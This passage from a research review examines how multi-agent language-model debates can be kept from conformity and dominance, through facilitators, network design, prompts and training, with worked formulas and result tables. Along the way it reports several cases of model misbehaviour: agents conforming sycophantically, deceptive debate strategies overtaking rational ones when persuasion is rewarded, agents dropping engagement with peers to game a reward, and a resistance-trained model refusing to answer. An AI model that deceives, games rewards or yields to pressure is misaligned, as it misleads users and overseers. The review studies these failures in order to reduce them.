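Wu and colleagues address conformity more directly with a method called DEAR, which trains two small controllers and leaves the debaters' weights unchanged. After each round, software measures how similar each pair of agents is in its conclusions and its reasoning. One controller then selects which peers each agent will read, and the other sets how much randomness to allow in each agent's next response. Both controllers learn from whether the panel's final answer is right.

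The controllers work from these similarities without reading the arguments. Let $e_{ij}$ be the similarity between agents $i$ and $j$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $V$ be the number of agents. The uncertainty assigned to agent $i$ is

$u_i = \frac{V}{V + \sum_j e_{ij}}$

Suppose B and C in the treasure-chest panel have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.5 to A. A's uncertainty is 3/(3 + 1.0) = 0.75, while B's and C's is 3/(3 + 1.4) = 0.68. The higher score identifies A as the dissenter, but a dissenter who was wrong would get the same score.

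One example of the controller's effect comes from a graduate-level physics question in which three agents had to work out how many loops a diagram contained. One agent correctly answered three, and the other two answered six. DEAR gave the dissenter no peers to read in the next round, so it faced no pressure to change its answer, but let the other two read everyone. One of them reworked the formula, found its mistake and switched to three, and the last agent followed a round later.

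Wu and colleagues used three copies of Qwen3-8B to measure how often minority answers changed to the majority answer in the next round. The harmful rate is the share of right minority answers that changed to a wrong majority answer, and the helpful rate is the share of wrong minority answers that changed to a right one.

| | Harmful rate, ordinary debate | Harmful rate, DEAR | Helpful rate, ordinary debate | Helpful rate, DEAR |
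|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 43.3% | 12.5% | 65.2% | 84.2% |
| Competition maths | 51.4% | 18.3% | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| School science | 22.5% | 14.2% | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| Common misconceptions | 41.7% | 18.3% | 79.3% | 86.7% |

With DEAR, agents became more selective about when to join the majority, and accuracy rose above ordinary debate and a plain vote. On questions about common misconceptions, DEAR scored 80.8%, the vote 74.0% and ordinary debate 68.8%. On grade-school maths, the three were within a point of one another because there were few errors left to correct.

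These rates may rest on few cases. On grade-school maths, ordinary debate got only about 26 of 400 questions wrong, so an agent with the right answer can't have faced a wrong majority very often. The rates also don't separate peer influence from changes agents would have made alone. Wu and colleagues tested a version in which no agent read any peer, and it did worse than the full method, so the messages seem to have been useful. But the second controller still adjusted randomness in that version, so it is an imperfect test of what agents would do by reflecting alone.

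DEAR also helped newer models. Average accuracy on three maths sets rose from 49.3% with ordinary debate to 62.6% with DEAR for panels of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 51.1% to 58.4% for panels of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each set had at most 100 questions, and the tests did not compare DEAR with a plain vote.

Mixing different models in a debate could matter more than choosing which debaters read each other's answers. On olympiad problems, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 23% in ordinary debate and 35% with DEAR. A panel of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 40% in ordinary debate and 44% with DEAR. Some of the benefit of mixing must come from the added models' ability, but DEAR also had less room to improve the mixed panel, adding 4 points instead of 12.

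The controllers need training questions with known answers, preferably from the same kind of task. With GPT-4o-mini, controllers trained on school science questions scored 83.5% on questions about common misconceptions.

 Controllers trained on grade-school maths scored 76.0% on the same questions, still above the 72.0% of ordinary debate.

### Fixing the shape of the network

A simpler approach fixes in advance which agents can hear one another. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared several arrangements of seven agents. In a ring, each agent hears two neighbours. In a complete network, each agent hears the other six. In a star, a central agent hears everyone and decides for the group. The agents judged whether 448 claims from the first half of 2025 were true.

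In the main runs, a formula set each agent's next answer after the agent had stated a view and a confidence:

$s_i = \frac{\alpha p_i y_i + (1-\alpha)\sum_j p_j y_j}{\alpha p_i + (1-\alpha)\sum_j p_j}$

Here $y$ is 1 for "false" and 0 for "true", $p$ is the stated confidence, and α is the weight an agent gives to its own view. The sums are over the agent's neighbours. The agent's next answer is "false" if $s_i$ is at least 0.5.

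Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a claim is true, all its neighbours are 60% sure that it is false, and α is 0.75. With two neighbours, $s_i$ is 0.31 and the agent keeps its answer, but with six, $s_i$ is 0.57 and the agent switches. The formula adds up the neighbours' confidence without dividing by their number, so it gives a larger neighbourhood more influence, whether or not language models behave this way.

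Han and colleagues also ran a version without the formula, in which agents responded to their neighbours' text. It is the better guide to an ordinary debate. These are the results for GPT-4o, which judged 70% of the claims correctly when working alone:

| Neighbours | Accuracy, formula | Rounds to agree, formula | Accuracy, text only | Rounds to agree, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 5.1 | 71% | 6.9 |
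| 4 | 83% | 4.1 | 74% | 5.7 |
| 6 | 85% | 3.4 | 76% | 5.0 |

Agents in denser networks agreed sooner and were somewhat more accurate, although the difference in accuracy is uncertain because standard errors reached nearly nine points. But when agents had many neighbours and gave little weight to their own views, the group gave more of its wrong answers with high confidence. Disagreement lasts longer in a sparse network, which gives a facilitator more time to notice it.

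The α settings are harder to interpret than they look. At α = 1 the formula ignores the neighbours, so adding more of them should make no difference. Yet GPT-4o groups agreed in 5.0 rounds with two neighbours and 2.9 with six. The agents had read their neighbours' reports before stating their views, so the neighbours probably still influenced them.

A star network makes one agent dominant by design, so the choice of that agent matters. The central agent's answer was right 82% of the time when GPT-4o was in the centre and weaker GPT-3.5 agents were on one side, and 77% of the time when the two models were swapped. The central agent also agreed more often with the side that used its own model. When GPT-4o was in the centre, it agreed with that side 87% of the time and with the other side 74% of the time. Han and colleagues read this as a bias towards familiar reasoning, but copies of one model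 would agree more often even if they never communicated.

Fixed networks also did poorly in Wu and colleagues' comparison. With six agents from three models, a star network averaged 58.0% across three question sets and a ring averaged 52.7%, while DEAR scored 70.0%. These models were old or small, and Han and colleagues also used models from before 2025, so the best fixed network for current models is still unknown.

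### Hiding identities and warning about sycophants

Another way to control exposure is to let every message through but hide who wrote it, as *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) proposes. This is worth trying because Soffer and colleagues found that models followed peers from their own colour-labelled group more often, even though the colours did not indicate accuracy.

Hiding identities could backfire if it also stops an agent from recognising its own earlier answer. Removing the text of that answer changed how readily Ni and Zou's models gave in. Removing only a name is a smaller change, so a designer would need to test its effect separately. Anonymity also discards useful information when one agent has a better record than the rest.

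*Too Polite to Disagree* (2026) takes the opposite approach and tells agents which peers are sycophantic. A sycophant's agreement adds almost no evidence, so if agent A learns that C copies whatever B says, A can count their opposing views as one opinion rather than two.

That works only if the warning is accurate. A facilitator that labels C a sycophant because it often changes its answer may be penalising an agent that corrects its own mistakes. To tell the difference, the facilitator would have to compare how often C changes its answer in debate with how often it does so alone. Even if C changes its answer more often in debate, it might be following B because B is usually right.

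### Telling agents to resist

Instructions are the simplest form of facilitation. In *FREE-MAD*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025) tell agents that some of their peers may be adversaries. Each agent must compare its answer with its peers' answers, look for flaws in their reasoning, and change its answer only if it is clearly wrong.

They describe the intended effect with a formula. The probability that an agent gives response $r$ is proportional to

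$P_{in}(r)\,e^{\beta S(r)}$

where $P_{in}$ is the probability it would give the response without peer influence, $S$ measures how closely the response matches what peers have said, and β is the strength of conformity. Cui and colleagues assume that β is normally positive and that a critical prompt can make it negative.

The same formula shows how such a prompt can go wrong. Suppose there are two possible answers, $S$ is 1 for the majority's answer and 0 for the other, and an agent working alone would give its preferred answer 80% of the time:

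| | Chance of being right if the majority is wrong and the agent prefers the right answer | Chance of being right if the majority is right and the agent prefers the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1.5 (conforms) | 47% | 53% |
| β = 0 (ignores peers) | 80% | 20% |
| β = −1 (resists) | 92% | 8% |

Resisting the majority helps a dissenter who is right, but it keeps one who is wrong from correcting its answer. On easy questions the majority is usually right, so most dissenters are wrong and resistance does more harm than good. Cui and colleagues say that agents become stubborn and less accurate on relatively simple tasks, so they offer a second version of their method without the anti-conformity prompt. To choose between the two versions, a user has to know how hard the questions are for the model.

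Hao and colleagues' prompt for independent thinking had a similar drawback. Of the peer answers it stopped agents from adopting, more would have helped than harmed. But Du and colleagues found that prompting agents to be stubborn improved the final answers. Resistance evidently helps some panels, but a single instruction doesn't enable an agent to recognize when its peers are right.

FREE-MAD also picks the panel's answer by scoring every answer given during the debate, rather than by counting votes in the last round. An answer earns points for each agent that starts with it. Later, it gains points when an agent keeps or adopts it and loses points when an agent abandons it. Changes count half as much as first answers in the first round of debate and a third as much in the second, because agents have had more exposure to one another by then. An answer can therefore win even if only a minority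 still holds it at the end.

The scoring assumes that agents change their minds because they have found a better answer. If every weight is 1 in the treasure-chest example, 595 starts with one point and 665 with two. When A switches to 665 to conform, 595 drops to 0.5 and 665 rises to 3.5, so the scoring treats A's conformity as evidence for the wrong answer. The method relies on the anti-conformity prompt to prevent this. Cui and colleagues report higher accuracy than existing methods on eight benchmarks with a single round of debate.

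*ConsensAgent* (2025) revises the agents' prompts based on how they interact. In principle, this could avoid making agents equally resistant to each other's views on every question. The method must still distinguish sycophantic agreement from honest agreement, which is often hard to do from the messages alone.

Yao and colleagues mixed agreeable and combative agents on a panel in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, so some agents keep disagreement going while others let the panel settle. But an agent's temperament doesn't depend on whether it is right. A combative agent may cling to the wrong answer, 665, and an agreeable one may give up the correct answer, 595. Temperament may also affect the tone more than the answers, as it did in Qian's debates.

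### Facilitating human groups

Lee and colleagues' trials of language models as facilitators in human groups measured participation, satisfaction and how safe people felt to disagree, but not accuracy. The benefits may not carry over to panels of models. A debating model always answers when the software prompts it, so under the standard procedure there are no quiet members to draw out. Copies of one model also share more blind spots than people do, so a facilitator that helps members voice what they already know may have much less to draw out of them.

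## The case for training the debaters

Facilitation doesn't change the debaters' own habits, but training can, using thousands of examples in which it is known whether changing the answer was a good idea.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and trains the model to make the better one more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, software gives each a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers can prepare preference pairs in advance, even from other models' responses, while reinforcement learning targets the mistakes the model currently makes. Supervised fine-tuning is simpler than both because the model learns to imitate good examples.

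### What to penalise

In the treasure-chest panel, where A has the right answer of 595 and B and C have 665, a penalty could act on any of these:

| Penalty on | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified flips | A loses points for switching to 665 | Penalising every flip makes agents stubborn |
| Overstated confidence | B loses points for claiming to be 95% sure of 665 | Honest confidence helps only if the other agents use it |
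| Harmful influence | B loses points when A adopts 665 | A might have switched anyway |

All of these depend on knowing the right answer, but a penalty on dominance itself wouldn't. It would lower an agent's reward whenever its share of the influence was too high, so A would lose points for persuading B and C of 595.

### Learning when to be persuaded

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tried to reduce harmful flips without losing the helpful ones. Their method, Persuasion-Balanced Training, gets its examples from branching dialogues:

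1. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answer a trivia question separately.
2. They take turns as persuader and listener. Different prompts tell the persuader to use logic, emotion or its own credibility, and tell the listener to be accepting or resistant. Each prompt produces a separate reply, so the dialogue branches.
3. A branch ends when the agents agree or after four turns.
4. Each reply scores a point if its answer is right, plus the scores of all the replies that follow from it.
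5. When two replies to the same message have different answers, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred example.

If A holds out for 595 and two later replies also say 595, A's reply scores 3. If A accepts 665 and the branch ends there, that reply scores 0, so the model learns to prefer holding out. The same procedure also produces examples in which the listener should give way. Examples of resistance were more common, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded some to balance the two.

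They then tested the trained models on dialogues in which half of the messages argued against a right answer and half argued for one:

| | Right answer kept | Right answer adopted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| Untrained | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Trained only to accept | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Trained only to resist | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| Trained on both | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
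| **Llama-3.1-70B** | | | |
| Untrained | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Trained only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Trained only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Trained on both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

A model trained only on resistance has no examples of when to give way, so it can score perfectly by always disagreeing. In some runs, the 70B model refused to answer, which explains why it also kept fewer right answers. A model trained only on acceptance can likewise score perfectly by always agreeing, and this training didn't even make the 8B model better at adopting right answers. Training on both kinds of example requires the model to learn to distinguish them.

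For the team debates, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired the 70B model with an untrained 8B model. When neither model had the training, accuracy on trivia questions differed by 8.7 points depending on which one spoke first. Both models gave their first answers separately, so the one that opened was also the first to respond to its partner. When the stronger model opened, it often yielded to the weaker one. Training the 70B model raised average accuracy over both orders from 71.7% to 74.2%.

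The same pattern appeared on common-sense questions, which weren't part of the training. The untrained pair averaged 78.5% when the weaker model opened and 73.2% when the stronger one did. With a trained 70B model, the figures were 77.7% and 78.5%. Training removed the drop that occurred when the stronger model opened, but it didn't improve results when the weaker one did.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tried to predict when a trained 8B agent would switch answers. The probabilities the model gave to the two answers predicted about 96% of its decisions, and how confident the messages sounded added almost nothing. That would make such an agent hard to dominate by tone alone. But they didn't run the same analysis on the untrained model, so it may have behaved this way before training. An agent that relies on its own probabilities would also probably keep a misconception it had learned earlier,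 such as the confusion between Virginia and West Virginia.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Later projects have turned to reinforcement learning. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, the reward combines correctness with stated confidence. Leaving out a scaling constant, it is

$r = \lambda_1 z + \lambda_2\,[\,z \ln w + (1-z)\ln(1-w)\,]$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $w$ is the stated confidence, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each part counts. The part in brackets is a log score. It is never positive, and it falls steeply when an agent is sure of a wrong answer.

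Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time. If it claims 90%, its expected log score is 0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1, or about −0.98, and almost all of that loss comes from the cases where it is wrong. Other claims give these averages:

| Stated confidence | 30% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected log score | −0.87 | −0.69 | −0.67 | −0.73 | −0.98 | −1.85 |

An agent that is right 60% of the time does best by claiming exactly 60% confidence, and the same holds for any other level of accuracy. The reward for correctness is still necessary, because an agent could otherwise get a nearly perfect log score by deliberately giving wrong answers and claiming no confidence in them.

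After this training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on hard questions fell from 26 to 17 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 22 to 15 for Qwen2.5-7B, but both gaps are still large.

A further stage applies the reward to answers that agents give after reading their peers' answers and confidence, so that they learn to use both. The theory behind it modifies the belief model from *Debate or Vote* so that each agent adds a peer's stated confidence, instead of 1, to its number for the answer that peer gave. Debate can then change average accuracy, which it can't do in the original model. For example, three agents might each start with 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, which gives each a 60% chance of being right. If right answers come with a confidence of 0.7 and wrong ones with 0.5, each agent's expected chance of being right rises to about 62% after one round. If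 both come with the same confidence, it stays at 60%.

During this stage, the agents learned to skip discussing one another's reasoning and write only a final answer. In response, the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced". This makes agents mention their peers, but an agent can write those words without considering its peers' reasoning.

The paper also has a method that needs no training. It samples ten first answers and starts the debate from five chosen to include as many different answers as possible. Averaging the results over the six benchmarks separates the two methods:

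| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote over first answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Varied first answers, no training | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Confidence training beat the vote by about one point for Qwen and two and a half for Llama. Varied first answers accounted for a point or less. Llama's trained panel did no better than a vote on one set of common-sense questions, but its accuracy on a graduate-level science set that wasn't used in training rose from 29.0% to 35.2%.

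The researchers also trained a version that rewarded correctness without the log score. When both versions used varied first answers, adding the log score raised Qwen's average from 74.0% to 76.0% and Llama's from 70.0% to 70.8%. So confidence seems to help, at least for Qwen. The results don't include a vote over the trained agents' own first answers, which would show how much of the remaining gain comes from the debate.

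### Practising on one's own disagreements

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, do make that comparison. They add a debate stage to a standard method that trains a model to solve maths problems alone. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and the software picks two. In the more successful version, one has the most common answer and the other the second most common. The next prompt presents one solution as the model's own earlier answer and the other as another agent's. The model must find where they conflict and give a final answer, which earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The software shuffles the order, so the model can't do well by always keeping "its" answer or always switching.

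The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition maths, with five agents and one round of debate:

| | Vote, ordinary training | Debate, ordinary training | Vote, debate training | Debate, debate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Part of the improvement comes from better first answers. But discussion also added 1.7 to 4.9 points to the vote, when previously it had added almost nothing. The extra training alone doesn't explain this, since the 4B model still reached 55.8% in debate when trained for 125 steps instead of 200.

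The averages are less reliable than they look because they give two sets of only 30 problems each as much weight as larger ones. On the largest set, which has 500 problems, debating still lowered the trained 4B panel's score by about a point.

The 4B agents also changed their answers for the better more often after training. Averaged over the four sets, helpful flips rose from 5.3% of answers to 9.4%, and harmful flips fell from 3.3% to 2.2%. Making the final answer count toward the reward was enough to produce this shift, without a penalty for conforming.

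Liu and colleagues explain the gain by adding a "private critique" to the same belief model. An agent still counts its peers' answers, but it also adds some weight from its own examination of their reasoning. Suppose the three-agent panel starts at 60% and each agent's critique adds one unit per round, 80% of it to the right answer. The expected chance of being right then rises by 2.2 points in the first round, 1.4 in the second and 1.0 in the third, because each unit counts for less as the agent accumulates evidence. The agents' errors also become more alike over the rounds, which weakens the vote. Together, these effects fit the results on three of the four sets, where accuracy rose in early rounds and later declined.

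In training, the model practises on one answer against another, so it never faces four peers who agree, as it might in a debate. Even after training, it remains vulnerable to long messages. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the task was to simplify an expression, but some agents invented a different question about it and answered that. Over two rounds, more agents switched to the invented question, whose answers came with much longer reasoning. Before the debate, wrong answers averaged about 7,100 tokens and right ones 2,200. Liu and colleagues suspect that the long answers crowded out the short ones. Nobody varied the length separately, but Ko and colleagues' experiment with longer adversarial messages makes this plausible.

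### Rewarding an agent's effect on its partners

Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, make an agent's reward depend on what its partners do next. A separate model, the verifier, estimates how likely each response is to be right. A response then earns

$R = \dfrac{V + \sum_k \gamma^k \bar{V}_k}{1 + \sum_k \gamma^k}$

where $V$ is its own score, $\bar{V}_k$ is the average score of all the agents' responses $k$ rounds later, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rounds count for less.

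With one round to go and $\gamma$ = 1, the reward is the average of the response's own score and the group's next score. A's original response earns 1 if everyone ends up at 595, but only 0.5 if everyone ends up at 665. B's 665 earns 0.5 if the group corrects it and 0 if the group adopts it. C gets the same reward as B in both cases, even if C persuaded nobody. The reward doesn't measure who influenced whom, though such accidental rewards may partly average out over many debates.

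Park and colleagues also tried extra incentives:

| Situation | The agent gains if | The agent loses if |
|---|---|---|
| It faces a wrong majority | it moves to the right answer | it gives up the right answer |
| It faces a right majority | it moves to the right answer | it gives up the right answer |
| Its own answer is right | the majority moves from wrong to right | the majority moves from right to wrong |
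| Its own answer is wrong | the majority moves from wrong to right | the majority moves from right to wrong |

None of these four training methods penalizes an agent for having more influence than the other agents. The penalty in the last row comes closest, but it applies only when the group's answer gets worse, and an agent that leads the whole panel to the right answer earns a bonus.

The incentive to resist a wrong majority had almost no effect. Agents facing a wrong majority gave up a right answer in 5.6% of cases, with or without the incentive. A stronger incentive to side with a right majority halved the rate at which agents left one, from 5.3% to 2.7%. The results for the incentives about influencing others are harder to use, because the differences Park and colleagues report don't match the definitions they give.

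The basic method improved debates among small models. Agents were trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. When they then debated grade-school maths problems, their accuracy rose from 67.7% to 72.0% over three rounds, while the accuracy of untrained agents fell to 64.0%. Training did not improve the models' accuracy when they answered alone, so they seem to have learned something about using a discussion.

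In the same setting, Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model to imitate 1,280 of the best debates from untrained agents, and its accuracy in later rounds dropped by about 11 points. They acknowledge that more examples might have helped.

They also argue that debaters should train together. In their simplified game, an agent can give its best conventional answer or contribute an unfinished idea that is less likely to be right immediately. Contributing pays only if

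$\pi\,(R_{syn} - R_{ind}) \geq R_{ind} - R_{col}$

where $\pi$ is the chance that the partner contributes too, $R_{syn}$ is the reward for succeeding together, $R_{ind}$ the reward for working independently and $R_{col}$ the immediate reward for contributing. If these rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0.3, the partner has to contribute at least 75% of the time. An agent that trains with a less cooperative partner will learn to keep to itself. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the argument isn't decisive in practice, since their model improved by practising on its own solutions with no live partner at all.

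### The case for rewarding persuasion

Some researchers would reward persuasiveness, which a dominance penalty would discourage. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, argue that an agent rewarded only for the truth can just state the right answer, so it has little reason to develop an argument that would work on new questions. To persuade a sceptical judge, it has to give reasons and anticipate objections. They also cite earlier work in which judges found the truth more often as debaters became more persuasive.

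To test this, the researchers evolved the debaters' prompts and left the model's weights unchanged. Two debaters read a story and defended opposite answers to a question about it, and a judge who hadn't seen the story picked a winner. Thirty-five prompts, in families such as rationality, authority and deception, competed in tournaments. After each tournament, the software dropped the worse half of the prompts and a language model wrote variants of the rest. This continued for 20 generations. One version of the experiment favoured prompts that won debates, and the other favoured pairs of prompts that helped the judge find the right answer.

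Reedi and colleagues report that prompts selected for persuasion matched or exceeded the others' accuracy on new questions, and that the gap between their accuracy on the training questions and on new ones was up to 13.94% smaller. In one run with a 7B model, prompts with better tournament ratings also led to more accurate judgments (a correlation of 0.89). But the prompts included a family that the researchers had deliberately kept inept, which would produce a strong correlation even if the good prompts hardly differed.

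In another 7B run, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. This is only one run, but it fits what we would expect from rewarding debaters for winning once deception starts to work.

Part of the conflict comes from treating two kinds of debate as one. Reedi and colleagues study debate for oversight, where someone always defends the other answer and the judge isn't rewarded for winning. In a panel that produces answers, the debaters are also the ones being persuaded, and if they share a mistake, nobody is assigned to argue against it. Rewarding persuasion there would encourage dominance whether or not the dominant agent was right. Park and colleagues' bonus is a compromise, because it rewards an agent for persuading the majority only when the answer is right. However, it requires a known answer, whereas a judge's preference is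 available for any question.

### When nobody knows the answer

The four methods that reward accuracy all train models on questions with checkable answers, such as trivia and maths. This is a serious restriction, because people often want a debate on questions that have no answer key.

One alternative is to treat the panel's own majority vote as the correct answer. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes the group behind the standard debate procedure, agents debate 500 problems and the vote is taken over the last round. Some copies of the model then learn from their own first responses that matched the vote. Others, the critics, learn from whole debates where they ended with the winning answer, including debates where they started with a different one.

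Over five rounds of this training, Phi-3's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems rose from 58.8% to 66.0% and Mistral-7B's from 22.5% to 28.2%. A single model trained on debate results stopped improving after one round, which Subramaniam and colleagues attribute to its responses becoming less varied.

The method can train debaters to conform. When A gives up 595 and joins the majority at 665, the software records a successful correction and trains A to do it again. This should help where majorities are usually right, but make matters worse where they share a mistake. The gains in maths don't show how the method would perform on questions where copies of a model tend to make the same errors.

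The benefits of training on checkable questions can also carry over to other kinds of question, though they shrink. When Liu and colleagues tested their maths-trained models on common-sense, medical and preference questions, debate raised average accuracy only slightly, from 73.6% with a vote to 73.8%. With ordinary training, debate had lowered it from 71.9% to 70.7%.

### Stubbornness and unfamiliar partners

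Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that a model trained to resist persuasion may become harder to control. When a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while their balanced model stayed at about 73%. That firmness is useful on trivia, where the user's doubt carries no information. But they didn't test cases where a user corrects an instruction or states a preference, and the same firmness could be a fault there.

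A trained debater may also have to work with agents without that training. In Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' teams, the weaker partner was untrained, but it was the same model that had helped write the training dialogues. Liu and colleagues replaced two of five debate-trained Qwen3-4B agents with copies that had only ordinary training, and debate accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9%. These partners were honest and closely related to the trained agents, so the test was mild.

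The risk is probably greatest for agents trained to use confidence scores. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, every panel consists of copies of one model, so the agents learn to trust scores from peers with the same training. If an agent without that training claims 95% confidence in every answer, the trained agents might give its answers far more weight than they deserve, and the training would have made them easier to dominate. Nobody has reported testing this. The newest model that any of these projects trained is Qwen3-8B, from 2025, so it is also unclear how much current frontier models, which have already had far more reinforcement learning, would gain.

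## Whether facilitation or training works better

Experiments on facilitation mostly use untrained debaters, while experiments on training mostly keep the standard conversation format, so comparing their gains means comparing different models on different questions. Song, Pala and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, because they tried both prompts and training on the same models and questions, though their benchmark, KAIROS, is more like a quiz than a debate.

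### A quiz with scripted players

The model plays alongside three to six scripted peers. It sees four earlier rounds of the quiz and the peers' answers to the current question, then answers once. Three things vary:

- **Rapport:** the peers agreed with the model in anywhere from none to all of the earlier rounds.
- **Current answers:** the peers support the model's own answer or oppose it, in an easy version or a hard one where any hint of the right answer is less direct.
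- **The model's confidence:** the researchers ask the model the question repeatedly beforehand and measure how much its answers vary.

The peers' answers come from those the model gave beforehand, so a misleading peer can give a wrong answer that the model was already prone to give.

Rapport is weaker evidence of reliability than a record of right answers, but it had a large effect on the untrained Qwen2.5-14B:

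| | Peers never agreed before | Peers always agreed before |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a right answer, peers support it | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Keeps a right answer, hard opposition | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Keeps a right answer, easy opposition | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Corrects a wrong answer, easy opposition | 67.1% | 72.5% |

Friendly peers cost the model many more right answers, while helping it correct only slightly more wrong ones.

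Song and colleagues tried an "empowered" prompt, which encouraged the model to be confident and independent, and a "reflective" prompt, which asked it to reconsider its first answer. They also trained five small models from 2024 on 10,000 examples from other question sets. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate the right answer after reading their peers' answers. In reinforcement learning, the models wrote eight responses to each question and earned a reward for right ones. The researchers ran the reinforcement learning both with and without peers.

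These are the averages over the five models and nine question sets:

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with peers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.0% | 51.2% | −3.8 |
| Empowered prompt | 59.9% | 52.4% | −7.5 |
| Reflective prompt | 55.0% | 48.2% | −6.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.2% | 44.3% | −8.9 |
| Reinforcement learning without peers | 67.0% | 56.7% | −10.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with peers | 65.6% | 60.7% | −4.9 |

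Models trained by reinforcement learning with peers were clearly the most accurate when peers were present, but untrained models lost the least accuracy when peers were added. The two reinforcement-learning versions are the best to compare because they started within 1.5 points of each other. Including peers in training raised accuracy with peers by 4.0 points, though this may partly reflect familiarity with the quiz format. The other 5.5 points of the gain over untrained models came from training without peers.

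The comparison is probably biased against prompting. The quiz told models to give their answer "without any other information", while reinforcement learning trained models to reason before answering. On competition maths, Qwen2.5-3B with the empowered prompt scored 63.4% alone and 34.2% with peers. With no special prompt, it scored 32.1% alone and 36.6% with peers. The empowered model probably worked through the problems when alone but answered immediately when peers were present. If so, much of the drop in its score came from skipping the reasoning rather than from peer pressure.

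Supervised fine-tuning seems to have taught the models to copy their peers. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B kept all of its right answers when peers supported them, up from 81.0%, and Llama-3.2-3B corrected 94.5% of its wrong answers under easy opposition, up from 44.1%. But fine-tuned models also gave up more right answers when peers opposed them.

The choice of training questions mattered as much as the method. After reinforcement learning on the full set, Qwen2.5-14B scored 71.5% among peers. After training on only the questions it had originally answered wrongly, it scored 52.2% among peers, though still 73.0% alone. That selection includes no cases where keeping the original answer is right, so the model may simply learn to abandon it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained debaters only to accept persuasion.

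Prompts worked better on larger models. In models above 32 billion parameters, the empowered prompt changed the relative effect of peers from a loss of 3.64% to a gain of 0.12%. In smaller models, it increased the loss from 5.65% to 11.25%. Song and colleagues report training results only for small models, so their work doesn't show whether training would work better than a prompt on a large one.

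### Why the most accurate model may not resist best

The change in accuracy is a poor measure of resistance to misleading peers. If $p$ is the share of questions a model answers correctly alone, $R$ the share of those right answers it keeps among peers, and $U$ the share of its wrong answers that it corrects, its accuracy with peers is

$A' = pR + (1-p)U$

Here are three hypothetical models:

| Right alone | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy with peers | Change in points |
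|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 85% | 15% | 53.5% | −1.5 |
| 65% | 85% | 15% | 60.5% | −4.5 |
| 65% | 78% | 28% | 60.5% | −4.5 |

The first two models respond to peers the same way. The second loses more accuracy only because it starts with more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. The last two lose the same amount of accuracy, but one is better at resisting misleading peers and the other is better at using helpful ones.

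Song and colleagues therefore also measured $R$ and $U$ separately. Fine-tuning lowered the share of right answers kept by about 16 points and raised the share of wrong answers corrected by about 7. Reinforcement learning brought the share of right answers kept back to within a point of the untrained models' and retained some of the improvement in corrections. So the models trained with reinforcement learning, the most accurate method, resisted misleading peers about as well as untrained models did. Their advantage came from better answers and more corrections.

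### Indirect evidence from live debates

No published study appears to compare introducing an outside viewpoint during a debate with training that penalises conformity or dominance. KAIROS doesn't make this comparison, since its peers follow a script, its facilitation consists of prompts, and its training rewards right answers without penalising influence.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* comes closest to comparing facilitation with training in a live debate. For both of its small models, confidence training raised accuracy more than deliberately varying the first answers did. However, the varied answers all came from the debaters' own model, so they couldn't add information the model lacked.

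A facilitator can benefit from training too. Shu describes an experiment by He and colleagues (2026) in which an untrained model read the whole debate and could overturn the majority. Only 42.7% of its reversals were right, and it lowered accuracy by 1.37 points. A trained component that intervened more cautiously was right 81.2% of the time.

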